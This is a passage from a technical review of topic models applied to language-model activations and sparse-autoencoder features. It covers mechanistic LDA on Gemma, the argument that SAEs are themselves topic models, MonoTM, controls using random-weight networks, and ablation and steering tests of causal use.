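Filtering leaves about 8,750 of the 16,384 features. The frequency limits described earlier remove some features, and GPT-4o-mini removes others whose descriptions are about grammar, formatting, stop words (such as "the" and "of"), programming or mathematics.

Filtering helps when describing texts because it removes the ambiguity described earlier, in which LDA could mix grammar neurons into every topic. It can also discard useful information. For example, some of the newsgroup posts discuss computer graphics, and programming features could help identify that subject.

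Filtering also changes what the topic shares mean. Suppose a document has 1,000 events, of which 600 come from a grammar topic, 240 from a legal topic and 160 from a financial topic. Removing the grammar features raises the legal topic's share from 24% to 60%, although Gemma processed the document in the same way. The 60% is a share of the events the researcher kept, so it is a poor measure of how much of the layer's activity concerned law.

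The limit on common features could remove much of that activity. Each remaining feature is active on at most 1% of the tokens in the SAE's training data, so 8,750 of them can average at most 88 active features per token. If the layer-10 SAE had 114 active features per token, like the one at layer 33, filtering would remove at least 23% of all feature activations. The share would probably be larger, because many of the remaining features must be active on far fewer than 1% of tokens.

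A language model needs grammar to predict the next word and must track brackets and indentation to write code. A topic model fitted after filtering cannot include the features for these tasks, however much they affect the output. To explain Gemma, a researcher would have to keep these features and handle the ambiguity they cause, perhaps by fitting them separately or by choosing texts in which their activity varies.

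### Dependence on layers, training data and labels

In the earlier version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues used layer 39 for newsgroup posts, bills and Wikipedia articles, and layer 10 for comments and poems. They had found that the later layer had more features for the themes of whole documents, but its features for poems were often only very broadly related to poetry. The latest version uses layer 10 throughout. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so about three quarters of the model's computation comes after layer 10. Good topics at layer 10 therefore show what information is available at that point, but not what the later layers do with it.

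The SAE's training data affects both the threshold and the frequency limit. Suppose a feature for sports reporting is active on 1.2% of the training tokens. The 1% limit would remove it, even though it could separate sports stories from other news very well. If a collection covers a specialised subject that was rare in the training data, the SAE may have no feature for that subject, whereas LDA on words can add a new term to its vocabulary as soon as the term appears in the documents.

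The descriptions are another source of error. Neuronpedia describes one feature of the layer-33 SAE as "references to filtering concepts in various contexts". GPT-4o-mini wrote this description from tokens paired with their activations. The site shows the feature's activity on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of general text. A description based on the strongest activations can miss a feature's other uses, as with the "prime factors" neuron.

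Descriptions affect the fitted topics only through the filter, but they affect every evaluation that uses GPT-4.1. In a topic about the Armenian genocide, one of the top features had the description "references to Azerbaijani cultural elements, particularly music and instruments". The refinement step removed it because of its focus on music. That makes the topic easier to read, but the feature is still one of the most probable in the fitted model, and it may respond to Azerbaijan more generally. Refinement also failed to remove a feature about judicial processes from a topic for poems, although the feature had no connection with the documents in which the topic was strongest.

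The method also requires an SAE for the language model being studied. This is less restrictive than when Gemma Scope appeared, because the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher could test whether similar topics appear in models of different sizes, but would first need to match the features, since feature 4,071 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 4,071 in another.

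### Which aim the scores serve

These scores serve the second of the three aims distinguished at the start, describing texts better. GPT-4.1 and the human participants saw a document and descriptions of its topics, but not what Gemma predicted after reading the document, so they would have made the same choices even if Gemma ignored every feature in the preferred topics. The scores do not serve the first aim either, because Zheng and colleagues do not relate the topics to any particular prediction, whereas Oved and colleagues related theirs to predictions about basketball players.

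There is good evidence that mechanistic topic models are useful for describing short or abstract documents, where features did better than words on several measures. The evidence is weaker for bills and encyclopedia articles, where word models often did as well or better and many feature topics cover much the same documents as word topics. Using the topics to explain the network would require interventions, and Zheng and colleagues run some by adding a topic's combined feature directions to Gemma's activations.

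## Whether a sparse autoencoder is itself a topic model

Mechanistic LDA treats SAE features as words and uses a second model to group them into topics. Girrbach and Akata argue that the features can already be regarded as topics. In their account, an SAE estimates how strongly each topic is present in a document. It works directly from a vector of numbers, so it needs no thresholds or counts.

### A topic model for vectors

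The argument starts from a generative model that Girrbach and Akata call the continuous topic model. This model generates a document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, whereas LDA generates the document's word counts.

| | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | Drawn from a Dirichlet distribution | Drawn from a Dirichlet distribution |
| Parts of a document | Words | Contributions |
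| Each part has | A topic and a word | A topic, a direction and a strength |
| A topic is | A distribution over words | A distribution over directions, centred on one vector |
| The document is | The count of each word | The sum of all contributions, plus noise |

Suppose the direction for law is (1, 0) and the direction for sport is (0, 1). Three law contributions of strength 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and one sport contribution of strength 0.25 add up to (1, 0.25). Law supplies 80% of the total strength of 1.25.

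These topics have no words attached, so to find out what a topic is about, a researcher has to work out separately which words or documents go with its direction.

### Deriving the SAE loss

Given an embedding x, one can ask which topic strengths most probably produced it. The answer is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and it depends both on how well the strengths reproduce x and on how probable they were beforehand. Girrbach and Akata derive the SAE loss from this estimate in four steps:

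1. Assume that a document has many contributions and that each is small. Their strengths follow a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers, with shape h and rate r. As the expected number of contributions M grows, h shrinks so that M × h approaches a fixed number κ. The combined strength of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθ_k, where θ_k is the topic's share.
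2. Assume that all contributions from a topic point in the same direction, d_k. Only the topic's combined strength, f_k, then matters.
3. Assume that the combined strengths of different topics are independent once the shares are known. Their total, s, follows a gamma distribution with shape κ and rate r. If κ is large, the total divides almost exactly according to the shares, so f_k ≈ sθ_k.
4. Treat every list of shares as equally probable beforehand, and set κ = 1. The total then has an exponential distribution, with a density proportional to e^(−rs).

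The embedding is now f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus normally distributed noise with variance v. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability turns the noise into a squared error and the exponential prior into a penalty on the total strength:

‖x − x̂‖² / (2v) + r(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Multiplying by 2v gives the SAE loss described earlier, with λ = 2vr. A large penalty therefore corresponds to expecting noisy embeddings or weak topics.

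The derivation covers the loss but not the encoder, which has to produce the strengths in a single pass. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that an encoder may return a worse solution than a separate optimisation for each vector would.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Steps 3 and 4 need different values of κ. Among documents whose shares are 50% law and 50% sport, law supplies between 40% and 60% of the strength in about 96% of them when κ = 100. When κ = 1, the figure is only about 13%, so f_k ≈ sθ_k is a poor approximation. Keeping κ at 100 would add −99 log s to the loss, a term that rewards a large total and is not part of a standard SAE. One can assume an exponential total from the start, but then the loss no longer follows from adding up many word-like contributions.

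The result also depends on which quantities one estimates. The derivation finds the most probable combination of a total and a list of shares. If one instead estimates the strengths directly under the same prior, the most probable strengths are all zero for every embedding, because every list of shares gives strengths near zero when the total is tiny, which makes the probability density at zero infinite.

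Giving each strength its own exponential prior avoids this problem and produces the same penalty. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the SAE loss this way, starting from sparse coding, which represents data as combinations of a few directions and involves no topics. Since the same loss fits models with and without topics, using it does not show that an SAE is a topic model.

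Sparsity is another difficulty. *Position* (2025) explains that the usual motivation for SAEs is that a dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. Many small contributions can fit this pattern, since they could all come from three topics. But under a prior that makes every list of topic shares equally probable, such documents are extremely rare. With 3,072 topics, the largest share would average about 0.28%, so documents drawn from the model would not be sparse. The SAE's output is still sparse, because the penalty often makes exact zeros the best solution.

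For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty, Girrbach and Akata give a different argument, which assumes that only a few topics contribute. The exact MAP estimate would require searching all possible sets of active topics, so they let the encoder choose the set and replace the prior with a constant. This removes the gamma and Dirichlet distributions from the loss, leaving little that is specific to a topic model.

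Assuming one direction per topic rules out concepts that need several dimensions. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a conversation about the days of the week, whose activations may form a continuous shape. They prove that if such a shape has at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different features for some neighbouring points. A researcher could then mistake one continuous pattern for several topics.

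Independent topics are hard to reconcile with hierarchies, in which, for example, a tennis feature is active only when a sport feature is. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their derivation applies only to SAEs with independent features and suggest extending it to newer designs with features at several levels.

When researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations, with one vector per token, each token counts as a separate document, and the loss also treats its features as independent of those at neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at up to 500 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance at the next one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also rose steadily over the course of a text, whereas under the SAE's prior the expected number of active features is the same at every position. LDA treats documents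 as independent too, but that assumption is more reasonable for separate articles than for successive words.

### Thematic components and steering

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are thematic components that combine to explain an embedding, rather than steerable mechanisms with a single meaning. They suggest that SAEs may therefore be poorly suited to controlling a network through single features and better suited to discovering themes in data.

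The derivation does not support the part about steering. Two language models could have identical activations at layer 10 even if only one of them uses the direction of a legal feature in its later layers. The same SAE would fit both models equally well, but adding the feature's direction would change the output of only the model that uses it. The loss does not depend on later layers, so it cannot determine whether a feature can be steered.

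An additive model does not rule out steering either. Shafran and colleagues' factorisation of neuron activations also uses non-negative sums of directions, and amplifying its features changed the text Llama and Gemma generated. The steering failures mentioned earlier are evidence of a practical limit, but Girrbach and Akata run no steering or ablation tests.

A direction for closing brackets could satisfy every step of the derivation, so the mathematics does not guarantee that features are thematic. Themes are prominent in these experiments probably because the text embeddings come from Granite-R2, a model designed to represent whole passages. Girrbach and Akata note that such embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document length, and that an SAE may pick these up. They did not test their topic model on a language model's token-by-token activations, where features for grammar and individual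 words would probably be more common.

### From features to topics of words

To compare an SAE with other topic models, Girrbach and Akata add two steps after training. They call the whole procedure SAE-TM.

The first addition gives each feature a distribution over words. For a document in which feature k has share θ_k of the total activation, the probability of a word is

0.3 × P₀(word) + 0.7 × (θ₁B₁(word) + θ₂B₂(word) + …)

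P₀ is the word's overall frequency, and B_k is the distribution to be learned for feature k. If "appeal" has an overall frequency of 0.001 and a probability of 0.02 under a legal feature and 0.001 under a sport feature, its probability in a document that is 80% legal is about 0.012. Including the overall frequency keeps common words from filling every feature's list.

They then merge the 3,072 features into 50 to 500 topics by clustering features whose words have similar meanings. Features that are active in the same documents can end up in different topics if their words differ in meaning. Zheng and colleagues instead group features with LDA, which uses only co-occurrence.

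The comparison covers eight neural topic models and five collections: newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. Phi-4, a language model, judged the topics in two ways. It took an intrusion test like GPT-4.1's, and it rated the coherence of each topic's top 20 words from 0 to 100. These are the averages for SAE-TM and three of the stronger alternatives:

| Model | Intruder found, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
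|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3% | 40.5% | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| TSCTM | 44.6% | 21.7% | 69.8 | 17.7 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9% | 31.8% | 70.2 | 50.8 |
| AVITM | 38.7% | 31.1% | 69.1 | 59.6 |

SAE-TM had the best average on both measures for every number of topics. It came second on diversity, behind TSCTM, which gives more weight to rare but related words.

CombinedTM, one of the two alternatives that also use embeddings, beat SAE-TM on the intruder test for restaurant reviews at four of the five settings, and for newsgroup posts at 200 topics or more. Its average is lower because it scored close to guessing on tweets. Without the tweets, SAE-TM's average lead over it at 50 topics shrinks from 13 percentage points to 7. The comparison does not include ordinary LDA, and none of the alternatives uses the same word-learning and merging steps, so it is hard to tell how much of SAE-TM's advantage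 comes from the SAE itself.

A test of relevance bears more directly on whether feature strengths measure topics. Phi-4 rated whether topics that were active in a document were relevant to it. It rated 38.3% of SAE-TM's active topics relevant, compared with 29.0% for AVITM, the best alternative. It therefore rated most of SAE-TM's active topics irrelevant, though some of these may have been only weakly active. Girrbach and Akata list the imperfect match between activation strength and topic importance among their limitations, along with the quality of the feature interpretations.

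### MonoTM

Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, also train SAEs on document embeddings but use the features as words for LDA. They weight each feature in a document by its strength, so they don't need a threshold. They set the number of topics to the number of categories in each collection, match topics to categories one to one, and use an F1 score to measure how well the two agree. For newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts, the micro-F1 score is the share of documents whose main topic matches their category.

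| Model | Newsgroup posts, micro-F1 | Scientific abstracts, micro-F1 | Reuters news, micro-F1 | Reuters news, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on words | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| CombinedTM | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| ECRTM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| LDA on SAE features | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Reuters stories can have several categories, and a few categories are very common. LDA on words had the best micro-F1, which depends mostly on the common categories, while LDA on features was slightly ahead on macro-F1, which weights every category equally. CombinedTM used the same embeddings as the SAE, so its lower scores cannot be due to a weaker embedding model. However, the figures for SAE features are averages over 12 SAE settings from a range that had performed well on these same collections, which favours the SAE features.

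Joh and Yu's large gain on newsgroup posts contrasts with the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose topics matched the labels slightly better with words than with features. Zheng and colleagues used filtered features from individual tokens in Gemma, whereas Joh and Yu used embeddings of whole posts and trained a new SAE for each collection. The two studies also used different numbers of topics and different measures of agreement, so the source of the features is only one possible explanation.

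Joh and Yu check whether a feature's label predicts its activity. One language model writes a label of four to ten words after reading documents in which the feature is strongly active, moderately active or inactive. Another model is given only the label and new documents, 30 active and 30 inactive, and predicts whether the feature is active in each. If it identifies 24 of the active documents and wrongly selects 6 inactive ones, the label's F1 score is 0.8, the minimum that Joh and Yu accept. A label so vague that the model always predicted activity would score 0.67, so a minimum of 0.8 is less demanding than it may seem.

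A plausible label can still fail. Two features for scientific abstracts had the labels "Rainwater harvesting for water resource management" and "Rainwater harvesting for sustainable water management". The first label scored only 0.33 and did not capture when its feature was active, while the second passed. The two features' activity was similar but not identical.

Features with reliable labels were not the best ones for estimating topics. For newsgroup posts, raising the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 in an SAE with 2,048 features reduced the share of features with acceptable labels from 35% to 14%, but raised micro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.66. Removing features with poor labels before fitting LDA generally made the topics match the categories less well, and stricter limits worsened the match further.

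MonoTM, the method Joh and Yu propose, estimates each document's topic shares from all features but describes the topics using only the reliably labelled ones. With the shares fixed, it finds the probabilities of the labelled features under each topic that best fit their activity. In a hockey topic, for example, "NHL hockey game and player information" had a probability of 0.40 and "Sports scores reported on Usenet newsgroups" had a probability of 0.05. The features used to estimate the shares and those used to describe the topics can come from different SAEs.

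These descriptions may omit features that helped to determine the topic. Joh and Yu measured how similar the activity of excluded features that would have ranked among a topic's top 20 was to that of the closest labelled feature in the same topic. The median similarity was 0.30 for newsgroup posts and 0.42 for abstracts, but only 0.17 for Reuters news, compared with less than 0.1 for randomly chosen labelled features. In the Reuters collection, a keyword rule classified 71% of the excluded features as concerning format, reporting style or numbers. Leaving them out is reasonable when describing the news, but a readable description can therefore differ from the information that produced the topic shares.

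Joh and Yu compare the resulting descriptions with word lists only through examples. A language model named one newsgroup topic "Gun rights" when given its top words and "American culture wars" when given MonoTM's features. The second name better reflected the topic's mixture of gun rights, sexuality and civil liberties. But in the Reuters collection, every method described the topic matched to natural gas as being about airline mergers. This mismatch arose because the one-to-one matching assigns a topic to a category even when none fits, so better labels make it easier to notice but cannot correct it.

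## Co-occurrence and causal use

Suppose LDA groups neurons 12 and 907 because both fire in passages about court cases. It is tempting to conclude that these neurons are part of how the language model handles law. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The neurons fire in the same documents more often than they would by chance.
2. They do so because they share a cause.
3. The network treats their joint activity as a unit.
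4. Later layers use that unit when they compute the output.

Event counts can directly show only whether neurons fire together more or less often than expected by chance, which requires a baseline. If neuron 12 fires in 30% of passages and neuron 907 in 20%, both would fire in 6% of passages if they were independent, so finding both in 15% would be a clear excess.

Neurons can activate together more often than expected by chance without sharing a cause. If they are in different layers, one may activate the other. Separate causes may also occur together in the text collection, as when every court judgment begins with a date. Even a single common cause may lie entirely in the text, since words such as "judge" and "appeal" already occur together there.

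Two neurons form a unit only if later computation depends on some combination of their activations. Suppose a later component receives only the sum 2a₁₂ + 3a₉₀₇. Raising the activation of neuron 12 by 3 and lowering that of neuron 907 by 2 would leave the component's input unchanged. If neuron 12 instead raises the score of "court" while neuron 907 separately raises the scores of dates, both neurons affect the output but they do not form a unit.

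The output must also depend on the combination. A component could compute 2a₁₂ + 3a₉₀₇ without anything after it responding to the result.

### Two toy networks

Take a network in which neurons 1 and 2 both output 1 on every French token and 0 on all others. The network's score for French words is

3a₁ + 0a₂

The two neurons have identical counts in every document, so LDA gives them nearly the same probability under every topic. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the score on French text from 3 to 0, but setting neuron 2 to zero leaves it at 3.

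More data would not help, because exchanging the two output weights would produce a network that has the same activations in this layer but depends on neuron 2 instead of neuron 1. Any method that uses only these activations must return the same topics for both networks. One of the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied resembles neuron 2, since removing it barely raised the error on French, although other neurons may have compensated for its loss.

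In a different network, neuron 3 fires inside quoted strings in computer code, and neuron 4 fires inside quoted speech in novels. They have the same output weights, and both add 3 to the score of a closing quotation mark. Later layers receive the same vector whichever neuron fires, so the network uses the two neurons as a unit. But in a collection of program files and novels, they never fire in the same document. LDA would probably put neuron 3 in a code topic and neuron 4 in a fiction topic. It might still group them if the researcher chose very few topics or some documents contained both code and fiction.

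Firing together is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for two neurons to share a causal use. Comparing output weights would reveal the connection between neurons 3 and 4, but LDA does not use those weights.

### Detectable events

Hathway and Goodman are concerned that machine learning may find structure in brain recordings that the brain could not use. They therefore recommend choosing events that downstream neurons can detect, such as a raised firing rate. They argue that these neurons will then also be able to detect a topic, because it is a combination of such events.

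This is a sensible rule for choosing a vocabulary. It would exclude, for example, an event defined by comparing a neuron's activity now with its activity ten seconds later. But an event that downstream neurons could detect may still have no effect on them. If neuron 2 had a non-zero output weight in a direction that no later component responds to, its firing would be detectable but have no effect.

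Detecting a topic is also harder than detecting its separate events, because some downstream neuron or group of neurons would have to receive signals about all the relevant events and combine them over the time window. Some of the mouse topics spanned the visual cortex and the thalamus, so signals from both regions would have to be combined.

In a transformer, requiring that later layers be able to detect a co-occurrence pattern rules out very few patterns, because every later layer can read the token's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. This vector usually has fewer entries than the layer has neurons, so some combinations of activations are lost, but a great many remain available. Later layers also receive the effects of the original activations rather than the discretised events. If the threshold is the 80th percentile, an activation just below it has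 almost the same effect as one just above it, although only the higher one counts as an event.

Hathway and Goodman suggest that topics with no visual receptive field and no clear location may reflect a variable they did not examine, such as movement or the animal's behaviour. This is plausible, but if any unexplained topic might match an unexamined variable, no topic can count as evidence against the method.

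### Networks trained on text with known topics

A better reason to expect a language model to represent topics is that they help it predict words. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Deep de Finetti* from de Finetti's theorem, which applies to exchangeable sequences such as the documents that LDA generates. For these documents, the theorem implies that the best prediction of the next word averages the predictions from all possible topic proportions, weighted by how probable those proportions are given the words so far. A network that predicts optimally must therefore retain any information about the topic proportions that affects the prediction.

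To test this, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from an LDA model with five topics. They trained a small transformer on these documents and then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the topic proportions from the transformer's activations. In the easiest setting, the probe identified a document's largest topic 82.8% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA fitted to the words and 85.8% for a model that learned one vector for each word.

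Individual words are such strong evidence of the topic that the probe might have learned the topics itself from activations that only identified the words. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training five transformers, each on text from a different topic model, and testing each on all five kinds of text. The probes did well only when the transformer had trained on text from the same topic model, which suggests that the transformer had learned something about those topics.

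In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) extend the argument to other kinds of data. In one experiment, they trained transformers on sequences of random numbers whose mean and spread varied from sequence to sequence. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the statistics needed to estimate the mean and spread, but the only individual number it could recover accurately was the tenth. The transformers seemed to have kept a summary of each sequence instead of memorising it. The theory explains why such a summary should exist, but not which neurons carry it or whether each topic has its own group of neurons.

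Probes also cannot show that the network uses the information they recover. In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) address this question more directly by examining the weights of a one-layer transformer that fills in hidden words. The text has ten topics, each with ten words that belong to no other topic. In one version, each word has its own input unit, attention is uniform, and a single matrix determines how much each visible word adds to the score of each possible hidden word.

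Li and colleagues prove that, with a very small penalty on large weights, the best matrix has one weight for pairs of words from the same topic and a lower one for all other pairs. In their experiments, 13.5% of the words are hidden or replaced at random, leaving 86.5% intact. For infinitely long documents, which the theorem assumes, the formula gives a difference between the two weights of

1 / (0.865 × 10) ≈ 0.116

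where 10 is the number of words in each topic. The weights themselves are about 0.108 and −0.008. All ten words of a topic have the same effect on the output, so only their total count matters, which makes them a unit in the sense defined above.

Without the penalty, however, the best matrix is not unique. Each word could instead contribute only to its own score, with a weight of 1/0.865, or 1.156. In an infinitely long document, a word's own frequency is enough to predict how often it will be the hidden word. Both matrices therefore make the same predictions, after a tiny correction for randomly replaced words. For a document split equally between two topics, they compare as follows:

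| | Grouped weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a word to itself | 0.108 | 1.156 |
| Weight to other words in its topic | 0.108 | 0 |
| Weight to words in other topics | −0.008 | 0 |
| Score of each word in the document's topics | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Score of one word after silencing its input unit | 0.045 | 0 |
| Score of the other nine words in its topic | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The input units have the same activity in both networks, so LDA would find the same ten topics. Those topics describe how the network with grouped weights makes its predictions, but not how the one with separate weights does.

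Ordinary documents are short enough that a word's own frequency is a poor guide, so pooling evidence from related words helps. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on documents of 100 to 150 words developed the grouped pattern in this matrix. When the researchers prevented either the word embeddings or the attention layer from learning, the other could still represent the topics. The text alone therefore doesn't determine which part of a network will represent its topics.

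### Shuffled events and word topics

Several comparisons can rule out uninteresting explanations for a topic without changing the network's activations.

Shuffling tests whether a topic could arise from firing rates alone. One exchange might swap a firing of neuron 12 in document A with a firing of neuron 907 in document B. Document A then has one more firing of neuron 907 and one fewer of neuron 12, and document B has the reverse. Many random exchanges of this kind remove the co-occurrence while preserving each neuron's total and each document's total. If topics fitted to the original counts predict new documents better than topics fitted to the shuffled counts, the neurons' firings are not independent, but that could be entirely because the words in the text are not independent.

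Another control, suggested earlier for neurons, is a second topic model fitted to the words of the same documents. Zheng and colleagues used this control for SAE features. They calculated the correlation between each feature topic's share and each word topic's share across all documents. They then paired the two most correlated topics, then the most correlated two of those remaining, and so on.

For congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the feature topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with their matching word topic. For emotional comments and poems, nearly all the correlations were below 0.5, and many were below 0.2. Newsgroup posts fell in between, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to features that capture aspects of style, such as argumentation. News stories had moderate overlap, while most topics for Yelp reviews and fiction were new.

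At a correlation of 0.5, one topic's share accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so the match is not close. A low correlation does not necessarily mean that a feature topic is new, because the comments are so short that two runs of LDA on the same words might also correlate poorly. The correlation between two such runs would be a useful baseline for deciding how many feature topics are new.

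Even a genuinely new feature topic shows only that Gemma's activations contain information that word counts miss. Later layers might not use that information, just as the toy network does not use neuron 2. The network may still use a topic that closely matches a word topic. The grouped weights that Li and colleagues describe rely on exactly the topics that LDA would find in the words. The overlap therefore measures how much the activations add to a description of the texts, and has little bearing on causal use.

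### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any topics in its activations must come from the text or the architecture. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a probe could identify a document's largest LDA topic from the activations of GPT-2 Small and of a copy with random weights.

| Collection and number of topics | Guessing | Random weights | Trained GPT-2 |
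|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 5% | 27.3% | 61.4% |
| Newsgroup posts, 100 topics | 1% | 13.8% | 42.3% |
| Wikipedia, 20 topics | 5% | 58.1% | 86.7% |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | 1% | 32.9% | 73.9% |

With 20 topics, the random network's activations were enough to identify the main topic of more than half the Wikipedia articles. This probably happens because a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and averaging these vectors over a document preserves a rough count of its words. Training adds a great deal, but comparing the trained network only with guessing would greatly overstate what it learned.

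Trained and random networks differ more clearly in their weights. Li and colleagues fitted LDA to Wikipedia and selected the most typical words of each topic. In a trained BERT model, the average attention between words from the same topic was 1.32 times that between words from different topics, compared with 1.00 times in a randomly initialised BERT. A random network can therefore pass on topical information from its input even though its weights have no topic structure.

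Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what the feature responded to. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a set of passages were marked in the right places. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

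The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower for the smallest. In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell close to 0.5. These scores therefore seem to depend more on each token having a consistent vector than on training.

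One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word or subject is absent from most passages. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE can then recover a sparse pattern already present in the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with non-linear layers may make activations sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

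In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models most features remained tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that good average scores for explanations are not enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation, though they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random networks.

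Comparison with a random network matters for topics too. If each of that network's features responds to a single word, LDA can still group the features for "judge", "court" and "appeal", because those words occur in the same documents. The resulting topic could be coherent and stable even though the network has learned nothing about law.

Anyone repeating the test with neurons would need to set new thresholds for the random copy, since its activations may have a different scale. The method of randomisation also matters, as Heap and colleagues found that copies whose weight matrices had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia with its original starting weights did. Keeping the trained token embeddings and randomising everything else would help show how much the layers after the embeddings had learned.

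### A second collection

Refitting the topics on a collection from another source is a limited check, because ordinary collections share many patterns. For example, "judge" and "appeal" occur together in novels as well as in court judgments. A researcher could learn more by constructing texts in which two properties vary independently.

| | With a date | Without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Legal passage | 250 documents | 250 documents |
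| Cooking passage | 250 documents | 250 documents |

If date neurons and legal neurons form one topic in the court judgments but separate topics in a different collection of texts, the original grouping came from the choice of texts. If they stay together, they are probably responding to some common property of the texts, but later layers of the model might not use that property.

### A processor whose workings are known

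Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested similar inferences on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated its 3,510 transistors as if they were brain cells. The processor's three "behaviours" were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

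In one analysis, Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, the relative of LDA described earlier, to find six patterns of activity across all the transistors. They compared these patterns with 25 known signals in the processor. Two patterns closely followed phases of its clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

The processor depends on these signals. But the clock runs whatever the processor is calculating, so finding it explains very little about how the processor adds numbers or follows instructions. Similarly, a topic over neurons could correspond to something a language model uses and still leave most of the computation unexplained. Jonas and Kording also note that the processor only started three games, so many of its functions may never have appeared in the data.

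Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording show five examples that they know from the design have no direct role in setting that brightness. They suggest that the relationship probably arose because the transistors' activity and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. A common cause like this can make a topic model's results misleading.

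The study also shows why even a clear shuffling result can be uninformative. Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, but activity across groups of 64 differed sharply from what independent transistors would produce. Transistors interact in simple ways, so finding that their activity is not independent revealed little about how they work together.

Interventions can also mislead. Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but it would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because it performs a simple operation that the game happens to need in order to start. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors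 would be more informative if the processor were repeating a single mathematical operation.

Language models don't come with a design to check topics against, but researchers can build small transformers that do. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a collection of transformers to implement known circuits while preventing components outside each circuit from affecting the output. A researcher could fit topics to the activations of such a network and measure how much of each topic's probability falls on components inside the circuit. Components outside it may still carry information about the input, like neuron 2 in the toy network, so a coherent topic could consist mostly of activity that does not affect the output.

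## Testing topics by changing activations

A researcher can test whether a topic's activity affects the language model's output by changing that activity while the model reads a text and comparing the output with that of a normal run. The researcher can either remove the topic's contribution or strengthen it, and these changes test different things.

### Turning a topic into an intervention

Ablation removes the contribution of the topic's main units. A researcher should choose units that are much more probable under the topic than overall, because ablating a neuron that fires constantly would disrupt the model's processing of every kind of text.

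For steering with topic k, the simplest direction to add is a weighted sum,

β_k1 w₁ + β_k2 w₂ + …

where β_ki is the probability of unit i under the topic and w_i is the direction that the unit adds to the token's running total. For a neuron, w_i consists of its output weights.

These probabilities measure how often neurons fire, not how strongly. Suppose neuron 12 has probability 0.6 and an average activation of 0.5 when it fires, while neuron 907 has probability 0.4 and an average activation of 3. The sum gives neuron 12 the larger weight, but its average contribution per event is 0.3 times its direction, compared with 1.2 times for neuron 907. Multiplying each probability by the neuron's average activation when it fires would correct this and also give the right sign to neurons whose events are negative activations.

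Ablation tests whether the model relies on the units in texts where they are active. Steering tests whether pushing the activations along the topic's direction can change the output, which might happen through a mechanism that is never active on ordinary text. For example, a neuron in a later layer might output ReLU(s − 20), where s is the strength of the topic's direction. If s never exceeds 5 in ordinary text, the neuron always outputs 0 there. Steering to s = 50 would make it output 30, and the text could change dramatically even though the neuron plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

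### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers commonly replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value in some other text. Suppose neuron A stays between 3 and 5, with an average of 4, while neuron B outputs 8 at a quarter of tokens and 0 at the rest.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value in a legal passage | 5 | 8 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
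| Mean ablation | 4 | 2 |
| Value copied from a cooking passage | 3.8 | 0 |

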